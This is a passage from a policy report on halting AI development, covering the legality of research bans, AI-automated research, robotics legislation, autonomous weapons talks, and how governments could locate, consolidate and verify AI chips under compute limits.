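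A ban on publishing research would be a prior restraint, like the government's attempt to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

Most AI research would not meet that test. The danger to a compute limit comes mainly from many modest improvements, and a judge is unlikely to find that a paper on making training 20% cheaper threatens the public immediately. A method for building superintelligence on a home computer might qualify, but a ban that took effect only after such a discovery would be of little use. The government would have a better chance of defending a law that prohibited certain experiments, because it would regulate what people do more than what they say.

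Mark and Scher also expect courts to accept a licensing system for releasing AI models if it gave developers enough procedural protection. Congress would have to create it. AEI argues that the president has no clear power to order a pause under existing emergency laws or the Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used to demand safety test results from AI developers.

Scher and colleagues suggest that the US "deemed export" rule could also help contain restricted AI research. Under this rule, an American company may need a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign employee, even inside the United States.

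Export rules exempt fundamental research, meaning science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. The exemption covers much university research on algorithms, but not companies' trade secrets. Existing rules would therefore do the least to restrict research that other countries can most easily copy. The government would have to narrow the exemption before it could use export law to keep such research secret.

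Much of this law is unsettled. Mark (2025) presents the analysis in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* as a starting point for further work.

### Nuclear secrecy and the Asilomar conference

The best American precedent for a research ban is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It made information about nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel secret by default, even if a private scientist worked it out without government help. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A government commission decided what people could safely publish. A similar law for AI would go further than the patent secrecy orders discussed earlier, because it would cover ideas that nobody had tried to patent.

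The Supreme Court has never decided whether the born secret rule is constitutional. It might have in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case as moot. Prosecutors rarely use the rule, partly because a trial can expose more secrets. Mark and Scher describe a man accused in 2008 of giving Israel documents that included nuclear weapons data. Prosecutors charged him with espionage, although he had also clearly violated the Atomic Energy Act.

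The nuclear comparison has another weakness. Mark and Scher point out that the basic science behind the atomic bomb was already public before the war. Building a bomb still required huge industrial plants to make the fuel. Much of the knowledge needed to build advanced AI is also public, but the amount of hardware required shrinks as methods improve. Controls on AI would therefore have to rely on secrecy more than nuclear controls did, and that secrecy would have to cover methods that thousands of companies use in ordinary products.

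Scientists have sometimes restricted their own research without a law. Around 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard and some of his colleagues held back results that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One of the papers they withheld showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had rejected graphite because of a faulty measurement. They relied on heavy water for the rest of the war and never had enough of it, so keeping the graphite result secret may have mattered a great deal.

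Biologists did something similar when they halted recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. The halt ended in February 1975 at a conference at Asilomar, California, where scientists agreed on voluntary guidelines that allowed most of the work to resume with precautions. The scientists continued to forbid especially risky experiments, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

Asilomar shows that researchers can agree to stop some work before anyone is hurt. But the biologists were a fairly small academic community, and no large industry depended on their experiments. They could also make many experiments safer by doing them in sealed laboratories, which would not contain a new AI training method once it was published. AI researchers also face much stronger commercial pressure. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked the government for help, which suggests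 that they did not expect the companies to slow down on their own.

### When AI systems do the research

Most of these plans assume that people do the research, which is becoming less true. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion.

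There are signs of a similar change at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports how often contributors to Codex, the company's programming tool, added code that would normally take very high effort. The share of working days on which they did so rose from about 2% to about 8% in the year to mid-2026.

If AI also made training methods improve twice as fast, the threefold rate would become ninefold. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would then need less than 10²² after about two years instead of four.

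Automating AI research would also make a research ban harder to enforce. Barnett notes that developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. Once a model could do AI research by itself, a secret project would need far fewer people, leaving fewer possible whistleblowers and researchers to interview. Scher's estimate that research effort would fall to 1–10% would also mean much less, because the threat of prison would not deter the AI systems doing the research.

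Governments could not easily reverse this by deleting the model. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a small portable drive. A country that destroyed every copy would struggle to prove it to its rivals.

AI models that do research would be easier to control than human researchers in one respect, because inspectors could automatically read everything a model wrote. Doing the same to a scientist would be a severe invasion of privacy. Scher suggests scanning models' work for banned research, or configuring chips to run only approved models. Both methods would work only on chips that inspectors knew about.

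It is also unclear how much automated researchers could achieve without more chips. Epoch AI has argued that the difficulty of dividing up a project and combining the results might hold back even millions of virtual researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms would bring only limited gains until developers had enough compute to use them. If either constraint holds, limits on compute would still slow AI that did its own research.

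Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, partly because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. METR's estimate suggests that this may no longer be true of the best models, so a halt that began now might have to restrict how people use those models as well as the training of new ones.

Scher proposes preventing future models from doing AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data. That would probably make them much worse at ordinary programming, and it would not affect the models companies already have.

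## Halting advanced robotics

No bill, treaty draft or campaign group appears to have formally proposed a general halt to advanced robotics. The closest is an essay from 2000. Scher and colleagues would keep research on robots for specific tasks legal, and robots are a side issue in most other plans to halt AI. Legislators have proposed much narrower limits on what people may attach to a robot, whose robots the government may buy, and which jobs a robot may do.

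### From Bill Joy to the proposals of 2026

In April 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine Wired. He worried that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics might each produce things that copy themselves and so could keep spreading, unlike a bomb, which explodes once. He also thought small groups might misuse these technologies with little more than knowledge, whereas building nuclear weapons takes rare materials and large plants. He called for "relinquishment", which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by giving up the search for certain kinds of knowledge.

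Joy's main precedent was the ban on biological weapons, which the United States had stopped developing unilaterally before an international ban followed in 1972. He accepted that verifying a similar ban on the new technologies would be a much bigger task, and that inspections would conflict with privacy and trade secrets. He did not draft a law or say which robots it would cover. He feared intelligent machines that could build improved copies of themselves, so his argument gives little reason to stop a company from making a better warehouse robot.

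The proposals of 2025 and 2026 add little on robotics. Sanders's data centre bill and ControlAI's British draft both mention robots, but neither would restrict robots themselves.

A complete halt to robotics comes up mainly when opponents reject it. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, called it irresponsible to suggest stopping all robotic innovation. He wrote the study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. The only source he gives for the suggestion is an essay by Scott Alexander about slowing AI. No legislature seems to have a proposed robotics halt to vote on, though somebody may have demanded one in a speech or a local campaign.

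### Weapons on robots

The robot bill that has progressed furthest in any American state is a Massachusetts bill about weapons. Senator Michael Moore filed the Senate version, S.1208. A committee backed it in September 2025, but it was still waiting in the Senate Committee on Ways and Means on 30 June 2026, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025). The House version, H.5444, passed by 155 votes to 1 and then went to the same Senate committee, according to the law firm Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*.

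The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* would make it a crime to knowingly make, modify, sell, possess or operate a robot that carries a weapon. A first offence would bring between 18 months and five years in prison, and a fourth would bring at least ten years. These penalties are much harsher than the fines of $5,000 to $25,000 in an earlier version described by the ACLU of Massachusetts.

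The bill exempts the US Defense Department, the Massachusetts National Guard and defence companies working within their contracts. The state's attorney general could grant waivers for education, entertainment or research into preventing the misuse of robots. Police could use an armed robot to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when somebody faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They would need a warrant wherever a human officer would need one. The exemption for police training refers to the wrong clauses, so on a literal reading the bill would bar officers from practising bomb disposal with an armed robot.

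A second ban, which also covers unarmed robots, would prohibit using a robot to threaten to commit a crime, criminally harass someone or physically restrain anyone. The bill has no medical exemption from this ban, so a care home might break the law if its robot stopped a confused patient from walking into traffic.

The legislature's formal session ended on 31 July, and the bill had apparently not become law by 30 November. That day, Guariglia (2026) wrote for EFF in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that no American laws protect people from police who deploy armed drones and robots. California's legislature unanimously approved its own bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it restricted the police too much.

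Robot makers support the Massachusetts ban. *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots* (Wessling, 2025) reported that Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot dog Spot, testified for S.1208 alongside two industry bodies. The company's lawyer mentioned online videos of people mounting machine guns on robot dogs. Boston Dynamics and five other robotics developers had pledged in 2022 not to arm their robots. A halt to robotics would end these companies' business, but a law against arming robots protects their reputation and loses them few sales.

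The same legislators also want to advance robotics. Mintz thought the Senate might add the weapons ban to an economic development bill. That bill would authorise $25 million for robotics research, according to EIN Presswire's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*.

### Chinese robots and humanoid teachers

The concern in Congress is where robots come from. The American Bazaar, citing Reuters, reported in spring 2026 that senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, the leading Senate Democrat, planned to introduce the American Security Robotics Act. It would stop the federal government from buying, operating or spending money on ground robots, including humanoids, made by adversaries such as China. The bill could allow limited exceptions for research or for controlled tests by defence and law enforcement agencies.

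The sponsors fear that a robot with cameras and microphones could send data to China or let someone there control it. Their ban would not apply to companies and households that buy robots with their own money. Like Sanders's bills, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

*Bills introduced to strengthen U.S. robotics competitiveness, humanoid security* (Demaitre, 2026) describes a similar bill, the Humanoid ROBOT Act, from senators Bill Cassidy and Chris Coons. It would stop the federal government from acquiring AI-equipped humanoids from certain foreign suppliers, including companies that supply the Chinese, Iranian, North Korean or Russian armed forces. Cassidy says he is keeping Chinese robots out of American workplaces and homes, but a ban on federal purchases would not stop private employers or households from buying them.

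Neither bill would slow American robotics, and both might help it by removing foreign competition. A third bill, the National Commission on Robotics Act, would create a commission of 18 experts to advise Congress on keeping the United States ahead in robotics. Boston Dynamics' vice president of policy called it the first federal legislation to support the industry.

New York's bill concerns a single job. The Salamanca school district planned to put Sally, a humanoid robot made by Realbotix, in a high school classroom in autumn 2026. Sally has silicone skin, long hair and facial expressions, and came with an AI avatar that would give pupils personalised help. The district paused the plan after the state's education commissioner wrote with concerns about the effect on pupils.

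According to Humanoid.guide's *New York bill would ban AI humanoid school robots from teaching*, New York state senators proposed requiring school districts and charter schools to adopt written policies against using AI humanoids for teachers' work, including classroom lessons, individual tutoring and grading. Schools could still use chatbots, and the listed duties do not include cleaning or carrying. The legislature expects to consider the bill in January 2027.

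Realbotix's chief executive objects that a statewide ban would come before anyone has tried the robot in a classroom. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, a co-sponsor, argues for waiting because no research shows how such robots affect children's social and emotional development. The dispute resembles the one over halting AI, where each side also thinks the other should have to produce the evidence. But much less is at stake here, because pupils can still get the same help from software on a laptop if the ban is a mistake.

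### The talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding on each strike. On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva under the UN-backed Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on these weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

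The agreement bans nothing so far. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Most countries wanted a binding treaty, but the United States and Russia opposed one. The experts still have to decide which weapons to prohibit and which to regulate, so the exemptions are not yet known. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable weapons and weapons that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

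The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador saying that technology is moving faster than diplomacy. Brazil and six other countries had proposed immediate negotiations. Activists say armed forces have already used drones that can strike targets independently. If the activists are right, the experts at the talks will be writing rules for weapons that some armies already own and will not want to give up.

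These measures would do little about the two main worries behind a general robot halt, which are lost jobs and AI that no longer depends on people. A company could obey all of them and still build a million humanoids for warehouses, because the school bill would protect only one kind of job and the weapons rules would limit only one kind of physical action.

### Which machines would a halt cover?

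A general halt would need a definition of a robot, and H.5444 already has one. It covers a device "capable of locomotion, navigation, movement or flight" that works at a distance from its operator or supervisor, whether it follows commands, responds to its sensors or does both.

| Machine | Would the definition cover it? |
|---|---|
| Factory arm | Yes. It moves on command while its supervisor stands outside a safety fence. |
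| Surgical robot | Probably. Its arms follow the commands of a surgeon who sits at a console, often in the same room. |
| Self-driving car | Yes when it drives without anyone on board to supervise it. Probably not when a driver is watching the road from inside. |
| Humanoid | Yes when it works alone. Perhaps not when its supervisor stands beside it. |

The definition treats a factory arm that repeats one weld much like a humanoid that can learn new jobs. It would also cover a robot vacuum cleaner and a remote-controlled toy car. This breadth does little harm in a law about weapons, because few people want to arm household machines. In a general halt, the same definition would stop work on a huge number of ordinary machines. It might also miss a humanoid if its owner paid someone to stand next to it.

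A narrower law could cover only machines that sense, decide and act with little human direction. It would still cover driverless cars and humanoid robots, but it would exclude surgical robots, because surgeons direct them, and factory arms that repeat one weld. If a factory gave one of those arms a camera and software for picking loose parts out of a bin, the law would arguably cover it too.

Software updates create a larger problem for this version. A company could sell a humanoid robot that a worker controls remotely, then later send it a program that lets it work alone. An inspector who examined the robot before the update would have found nothing illegal. Regulators would have to check updates for as long as people used the robot, much as they would have to check what a data centre was doing with its chips.

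New York's approach depends on human form, which officials can easily recognise. It makes sense in a classroom, where legislators worry about how children respond to a machine that looks like a person. It would work badly in a general halt, because a manufacturer could put the same arms and AI on wheels to avoid the rule.

American officials can calculate a performance score for an AI chip and set a limit, but robots have no equivalent score. Regulators might measure how long a robot can work without help, though one that runs for a month in a tidy warehouse might fail within minutes in a family kitchen. The result would depend on the test, and a company could improve the robot's performance with new software after it had passed.

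### Motors, sensors, batteries and software

A halt could aim at robot parts instead of finished robots. This approach works for AI chips because only a few firms can do each step of making one, but most of a robot consists of parts that many companies make for other products.

| Part | What else uses it | Value as a control point |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | Cars, drones, factory machines | Some, because many motors need strong magnets that come mostly from China |
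| Sensors | Phones, cars, security cameras | Little, because there are many suppliers |
| Batteries | Electric cars, laptops, power tools | Little, because robots can use the same cells |
| Software | Often written for robots, but built on general AI methods | Little once somebody has released it, because anyone can copy it |
| Advanced processors | Phones, games, data centres | High, because few fabs can make them |

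Magnets are the strongest control point outside computing. A humanoid robot needs dozens of small, powerful motors, and the best magnets for them contain rare-earth metals, whose supply China dominates. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for some of these magnets. Elon Musk said that month that the controls had affected production of Optimus, the humanoid Tesla is developing.

But only China could make full use of this control point, and Chinese companies want to sell robots. China could slow foreign rivals by withholding magnets without slowing its own industry. The United States is in a weak position to do the same to China. Demaitre reports that Tesla and other American manufacturers rely on Chinese components for their humanoids, and that many American laboratories use robots from the Chinese company Unitree.

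Finished robots are easier to control than their parts. In early 2026 Tesla announced that it was converting part of its car production in California to make its humanoid robot, Optimus. A government could easily find a factory of that size and order it to stop. It could also require owners to register their humanoids, as they register cars. Small workshops would be harder to find, since they could buy ordinary motors and batteries and assemble a few robots at a time, but they could not easily make enough to threaten many jobs.

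### Thierer's objections

Thierer accepts that physical machines are easier to control than software. He calls drones and other robotic weapons "tangible and trackable", like firearms, and says they may need some precautionary regulation. But he argues that the software behind them is neither tangible nor trackable. He adds that people can do today's AI research at home on ordinary computers, so a ban on killer robots would do little to slow the race to build better AI.

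Thierer's point about home computers relies on an article from 2016 and is weaker than it looks. Small teams can still develop useful methods with little hardware, as Barnett found, but they could not train a leading model that way. Thierer's point about copying is stronger, because once a company has trained a model that can control a robot, anyone who gets the file can install it on many machines.

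Thierer's second objection is that the same technology has good and bad uses. A powered suit that lets a soldier carry heavier equipment could help a paralysed person walk, and the AI that guides a killer robot could guide one that does dangerous work or helps in a hospital. He argues that because the basic science is largely the same, inspectors would have to watch all the research, not only the harmful part, and researchers who feared for their trade secrets might abandon useful projects.

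This is a strong objection to a ban on robotics research, but a much weaker one to the Massachusetts bill, which lets engineers develop whatever robot they like and punishes people who put a gun on it. The bill relies on a weapon being a separate object that a police officer can see. A general halt could not do that, because it would forbid the machine's ability to work by itself.

Thierer's third objection is that rival countries will not agree. Russia had already said that it would not comply with a ban on killer robots, and the United States, Britain, Australia and Israel had also opposed one. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, refused to sign the 1997 treaty against land mines. Even countries that sign may not comply. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention on biological weapons and then secretly developed them on a massive scale. The convention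 was Joy's main precedent, so this violation seriously weakens his case.

The Geneva talks so far support Thierer's argument, since the United States and Russia again resisted binding rules. But in his land mine example, most countries joined a ban even though the largest military powers did not. A partial treaty can reduce the harm from a weapon whose effects are mostly local. It would do less to stop the spread of commercial robots, because companies in the countries that stayed out could supply the whole world market.

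Thierer prefers constant communication between governments, companies and professional bodies, along with informal standards. He also wants the United States to develop the same military technology as its adversaries. His approach doesn't require every country to agree, but it leaves each government free to build whatever it thinks its rivals might be building.

### Would limits on AI chips slow robots too?

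Supporters of hardware limits can reply to Thierer's point about software that the most capable robots learn much of their behaviour, and that developers train them on the same AI chips that train language models. A government that controlled those chips would not need to find every copy of a robot program, because it could stop companies from training much better ones. If it also stopped chips from improving, humanoids would have to rely on today's processors, which would be a real handicap because they run on batteries and can carry only limited computing hardware.

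The limits might not affect robots very much, however. A model that has to run on a robot is usually far smaller than a leading language model. A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute is:

compute in FLOP = 6 × number of weights × pieces of training data

A company that trained a robot model with 5 billion weights on a trillion pieces of data would need 6 × (5 × 10⁹) × 10¹², or 3 × 10²², FLOP. Scher and colleagues would ban only training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about 33 times as much. They would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP, including this one. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, the company could train an equivalent model without meeting that requirement after about a year.

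A robot developer might also train a small model on the outputs of a large general one. A compute limit would keep the large model from improving, which would slow progress in robots somewhat. But companies could keep making humanoids that run on existing models. For someone worried about warehouse jobs, the number of robots matters as much as their capability, and chip limits would have little effect on the number unless they also restricted the processors inside the robots.

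These limits also do not seem intended for use against robots. MIRI's draft exempts self-driving cars, as Aguirre would. A system that can only drive does not bring superintelligence much closer, but it could still put lorry drivers out of work. A legislature that wanted to protect their jobs would need a separate law restricting driverless vehicles.

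## Finding and monitoring the chips already in use

A law that stopped fabs from making AI chips would leave every installed chip running. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Their combined capacity was also about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably in operation by then, and the rest were still in transit to data centres, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. If the stock kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, it is now close to 50 million.

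These chips would take years to wear out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that people disagree about how long AI hardware lasts, but that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. Developers have typically stopped training leading models on a chip about four years after its release. They switched because better chips had arrived, so under a production ban they would have good reason to keep the old ones running.

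A few companies own most of the world's AI compute, which helps inspectors. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter and Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that about 72% of the compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

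The American government could therefore account for most of the world's AI chips by questioning five companies, but that would not be enough. If inspectors found 99.9% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, they would still miss 20,000. Those chips, if connected, would need only about 14 hours to finish the largest training run that Scher and colleagues would allow. The danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total, so Scher and colleagues reject the argument that a halt can ignore old chips because new ones will soon outnumber them.

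### The 16-chip line

Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a strict limit by recent standards. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. The ban would let people keep using both models but prohibit training new ones on that scale.

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites supports both this ban and the monitoring of runs above 10²² FLOP. The choice of 16 depends on how long a small group of chips needs to reach each threshold:

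time = total compute ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a format called FP8. If the chips achieve half their rated speed, 16 of them perform 16 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, operations a second. They reach 10²² FLOP in about 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. (The four years given earlier for the same chips assumed 16-bit numbers, which halve the speed.)

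Someone with 16 hidden chips could therefore pass the monitoring limit in just over a week, but would need much longer to reach the threshold for the ban. MIRI accepts this gap in the notes to its earlier draft treaty, published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because it judges that training on such a small scale probably poses little risk if the law also restricts research. That judgement will hold for only a few years if better methods keep reducing the compute a given model needs.

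The rule counts chips that work together, so a developer might try to connect many legal groups of 16 over the internet. About 60 such groups would have the computing power of a 1,000-chip data centre, although slow connections would waste much of it. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on spreading a training run over many small sites.

### What the rule means for small owners

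A set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and very few individuals own that many. A few old games consoles would not exceed the threshold, and a hobbyist would need about 48 gaming cards as powerful as Nvidia's RTX 4090 to match 16 H100s.

A university laboratory or start-up could cross the threshold more easily. A start-up with 40 H100s in its office, for example, would have to report them and probably move them to a monitored data centre. It would still own the chips, and its engineers could use them remotely. MIRI does not consider this too onerous, since many companies already use rented computing power remotely. That is reasonable for ordinary software work, but a hospital or defence contractor may keep its chips on site so that its data does not leave.

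The rule would also affect more people as chips improve. By Nvidia's figures, one Rubin chip does as much 8-bit work as nearly nine H100s, so an office with two of them would already exceed the threshold. MIRI suggests in its notes that the agency running the treaty might have to lower the threshold to eight H100-equivalents, which would require even a single Rubin chip to be kept in a monitored building. Raising the threshold to spare small owners would allow each unmonitored group of chips to train a larger model.

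### Registration and consolidation

Under both MIRI drafts, governments would first find out who has the chips. They would require owners to report every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents. They could check these reports against distributors' sales records and interview technicians who know how to build data centres. Police could investigate anyone suspected of hiding chips. International inspectors would oversee the process in each country.

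Scher and colleagues considered voluntary registration, which would be easier to agree on politically. They rejected it because some owners would refuse to take part, and because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

The treaty draft is more lenient with individual chips. Governments would make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but would not have to register each chip. MIRI expects few loose chips to remain once governments have catalogued the larger groups. This may be optimistic, since a buyer avoiding attention could collect chips one at a time from owners selling old equipment.

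The next step is to consolidate the chips in declared sites. A large data centre could stay where it was, under private ownership, if it admitted inspectors. Only smaller groups of chips would have to move. Inspectors might locate the large data centres within days or weeks, but consolidation could take longer because the declared sites might need more space and power first.

MIRI also considers doing this in stages. Countries might declare every data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, then those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. This would help intelligence agencies keep up with checking the declarations, but it would give a dishonest government more time to hide chips. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty set a precedent for limiting a treaty to what its members can verify. It left underground nuclear tests legal because they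 were hard to detect.

### Why large sites are easy to find and small ones are not

A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws about 120 megawatts. A supply that large usually requires a substation and heavy power lines, and the electricity company has records of both. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, so the site needs rows of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Construction takes many workers and often attracts press coverage.

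Outsiders can learn a good deal from such evidence. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) catalogues more than 500 systems using public data. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had a capacity of roughly 105,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of that of Colossus 2. An intelligence agency with its own satellites and informants should be able to learn more than a research group.

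These signs disappear as sites get smaller. The table combines MIRI's rough judgements about detection with the time each site would need to reach the banned level of training if it ran at half its rated speed.

| H100s | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 120 megawatts | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 12 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.2 megawatts | 12 days | Unclear |
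| 100 | 120 kilowatts | 4 months | Quite difficult below about this size |
| 16 | 19 kilowatts | 2 years | Difficult |

The sites in the middle rows are the scheme's greatest weakness. A site with 1,000 H100s could break the ban in under two weeks, and MIRI does not know whether inspectors could find it. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $30 million, which many companies could afford. The site would draw no more power than an ordinary factory, so its electricity bill would not reveal it. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informants and searches.

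Sales records are useful because a few companies design nearly all AI chips and can say who bought them. But the first buyer is often a firm that assembles servers and resells them, so investigators would have to trace each chip through several companies. Public estimates are too imprecise to replace this work. Epoch AI puts the capacity of Google's own chips at between 3.1 million and 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and the gap between those figures is as large as the capacity of 140 hidden sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each. Google's internal records would presumably be much more exact.

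Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes two further gaps. A significant minority of the world's compute belongs to owners outside the large cloud companies, the leading AI developers and China. Epoch AI has mapped many of the largest AI data centres, but its map covers only a minority of the total stock. Governments would have legal powers that Epoch AI lacks, but would have to use them in dozens of countries at once.

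### Telling training from ordinary use

Once the chips are in declared sites, inspectors must check whether they are running permitted models or training forbidden ones. Article VII of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets the agency choose from several methods, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators might also have to declare what their chips are computing.

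Network traffic can help inspectors distinguish training a model from running a finished one, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results. Each copy of a finished model usually runs on a small group of chips, and the groups have little need to communicate. The agency could therefore limit connection speeds between groups, which would make a large training run very slow but still let customers get their answers. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to start with this distinction and add finer controls later.

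The distinction between training a model and using it is less clear than it used to be. Developers now improve models by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the successful attempts. Much of the computing in this kind of training consists of running the model, so its traffic looks more like ordinary use. A limit on connection speeds would hamper it less than it would hamper the older kind of training.

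Inspectors could also test an operator's declarations by repeating some of the work. Suppose a company declares that 5,000 chips spent Tuesday answering questions with a particular model. The agency could run a sample of the same questions through the same model on its own chips and compare the results. A mismatch would show that the declaration was false. To catch work the company had left out, inspectors would have to compare the declared work with the site's power use.

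These checks could expose customers' data or military secrets. The treaty draft calls for different methods at sensitive sites, and MIRI wants each check to collect as little information as possible. Governments may still refuse to let foreign inspectors repeat work from a military data centre.

If the agency cannot tell what a site is doing, Article VII requires the operator to switch off the chips, and inspectors would keep checking that they stay off. This is technically the simplest part of the scheme, because a chip without power cannot train anything, but it is also the most expensive for owners. A strict agency that doubted its own methods could close much of the AI industry, including the uses the treaty is meant to protect.

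### Which methods work today

Scher and colleagues think robust checks will at first require inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips. People can already guard a building, count the chips in it and confirm that they are off, but verifying from a distance what a running chip is doing is much harder. Engineers have proposed remote attestation, in which a chip sends a trustworthy report of the software it is running. Scher and colleagues describe the technology as immature and point out that owners of existing chips could decline to install the necessary update.

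MIRI's notes rely on 2024 estimates of how long it would take to develop better controls on the chips themselves. Aarne and colleagues estimated that it would take two to five years to develop controls that could withstand an opponent as skilled as a capable government, which would cheat in secret but suffer badly if caught. Weaker controls that might still be usable could be ready in months. MIRI saw no significant progress in the following year, so it did not shorten the estimate.

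The controls would then have to be added to the chips in use, and replacing those chips with new, secure ones might take another four years. MIRI hopes that engineers could instead modify existing chips in one to two years, if governments had already found them. In total, it would take three to seven years before inspectors could monitor most chips remotely. Until then, MIRI sees consolidation as the only workable method short of destroying the chips.

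Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Separate devices may appeal to China, which has little reason to trust security features designed by an American company. A government that defeated one method would still have to defeat the others, but many of these technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

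Monitoring also leaves the hardware intact. A government that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the banned size, in about four months. Other countries would have only that long to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and estimate that if the world had dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, as David Krueger proposes, a country that broke the ban might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still prefer monitoring because it lets people keep using current AI. Whether monitoring is the better choice depends largely on how quickly other governments would act after an expulsion.

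### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring a limited form of chip monitoring, though not as part of a halt. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, aims to stop companies from diverting American AI chips to China. A House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In early December congressional leaders agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

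The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track advanced AI chips sent abroad. An earlier text, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), let companies choose among site audits, regular certificates from an American company that controls the chips, and location checks by "ping".

In a ping check, a trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the reply time sets a maximum distance:

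greatest possible distance in kilometres = 150 × reply time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore receives a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, could not reply in less than 25 milliseconds. A smuggler could make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but not nearer. The check also needs a secret key inside the chip, or a different computer in Singapore could answer in its place.

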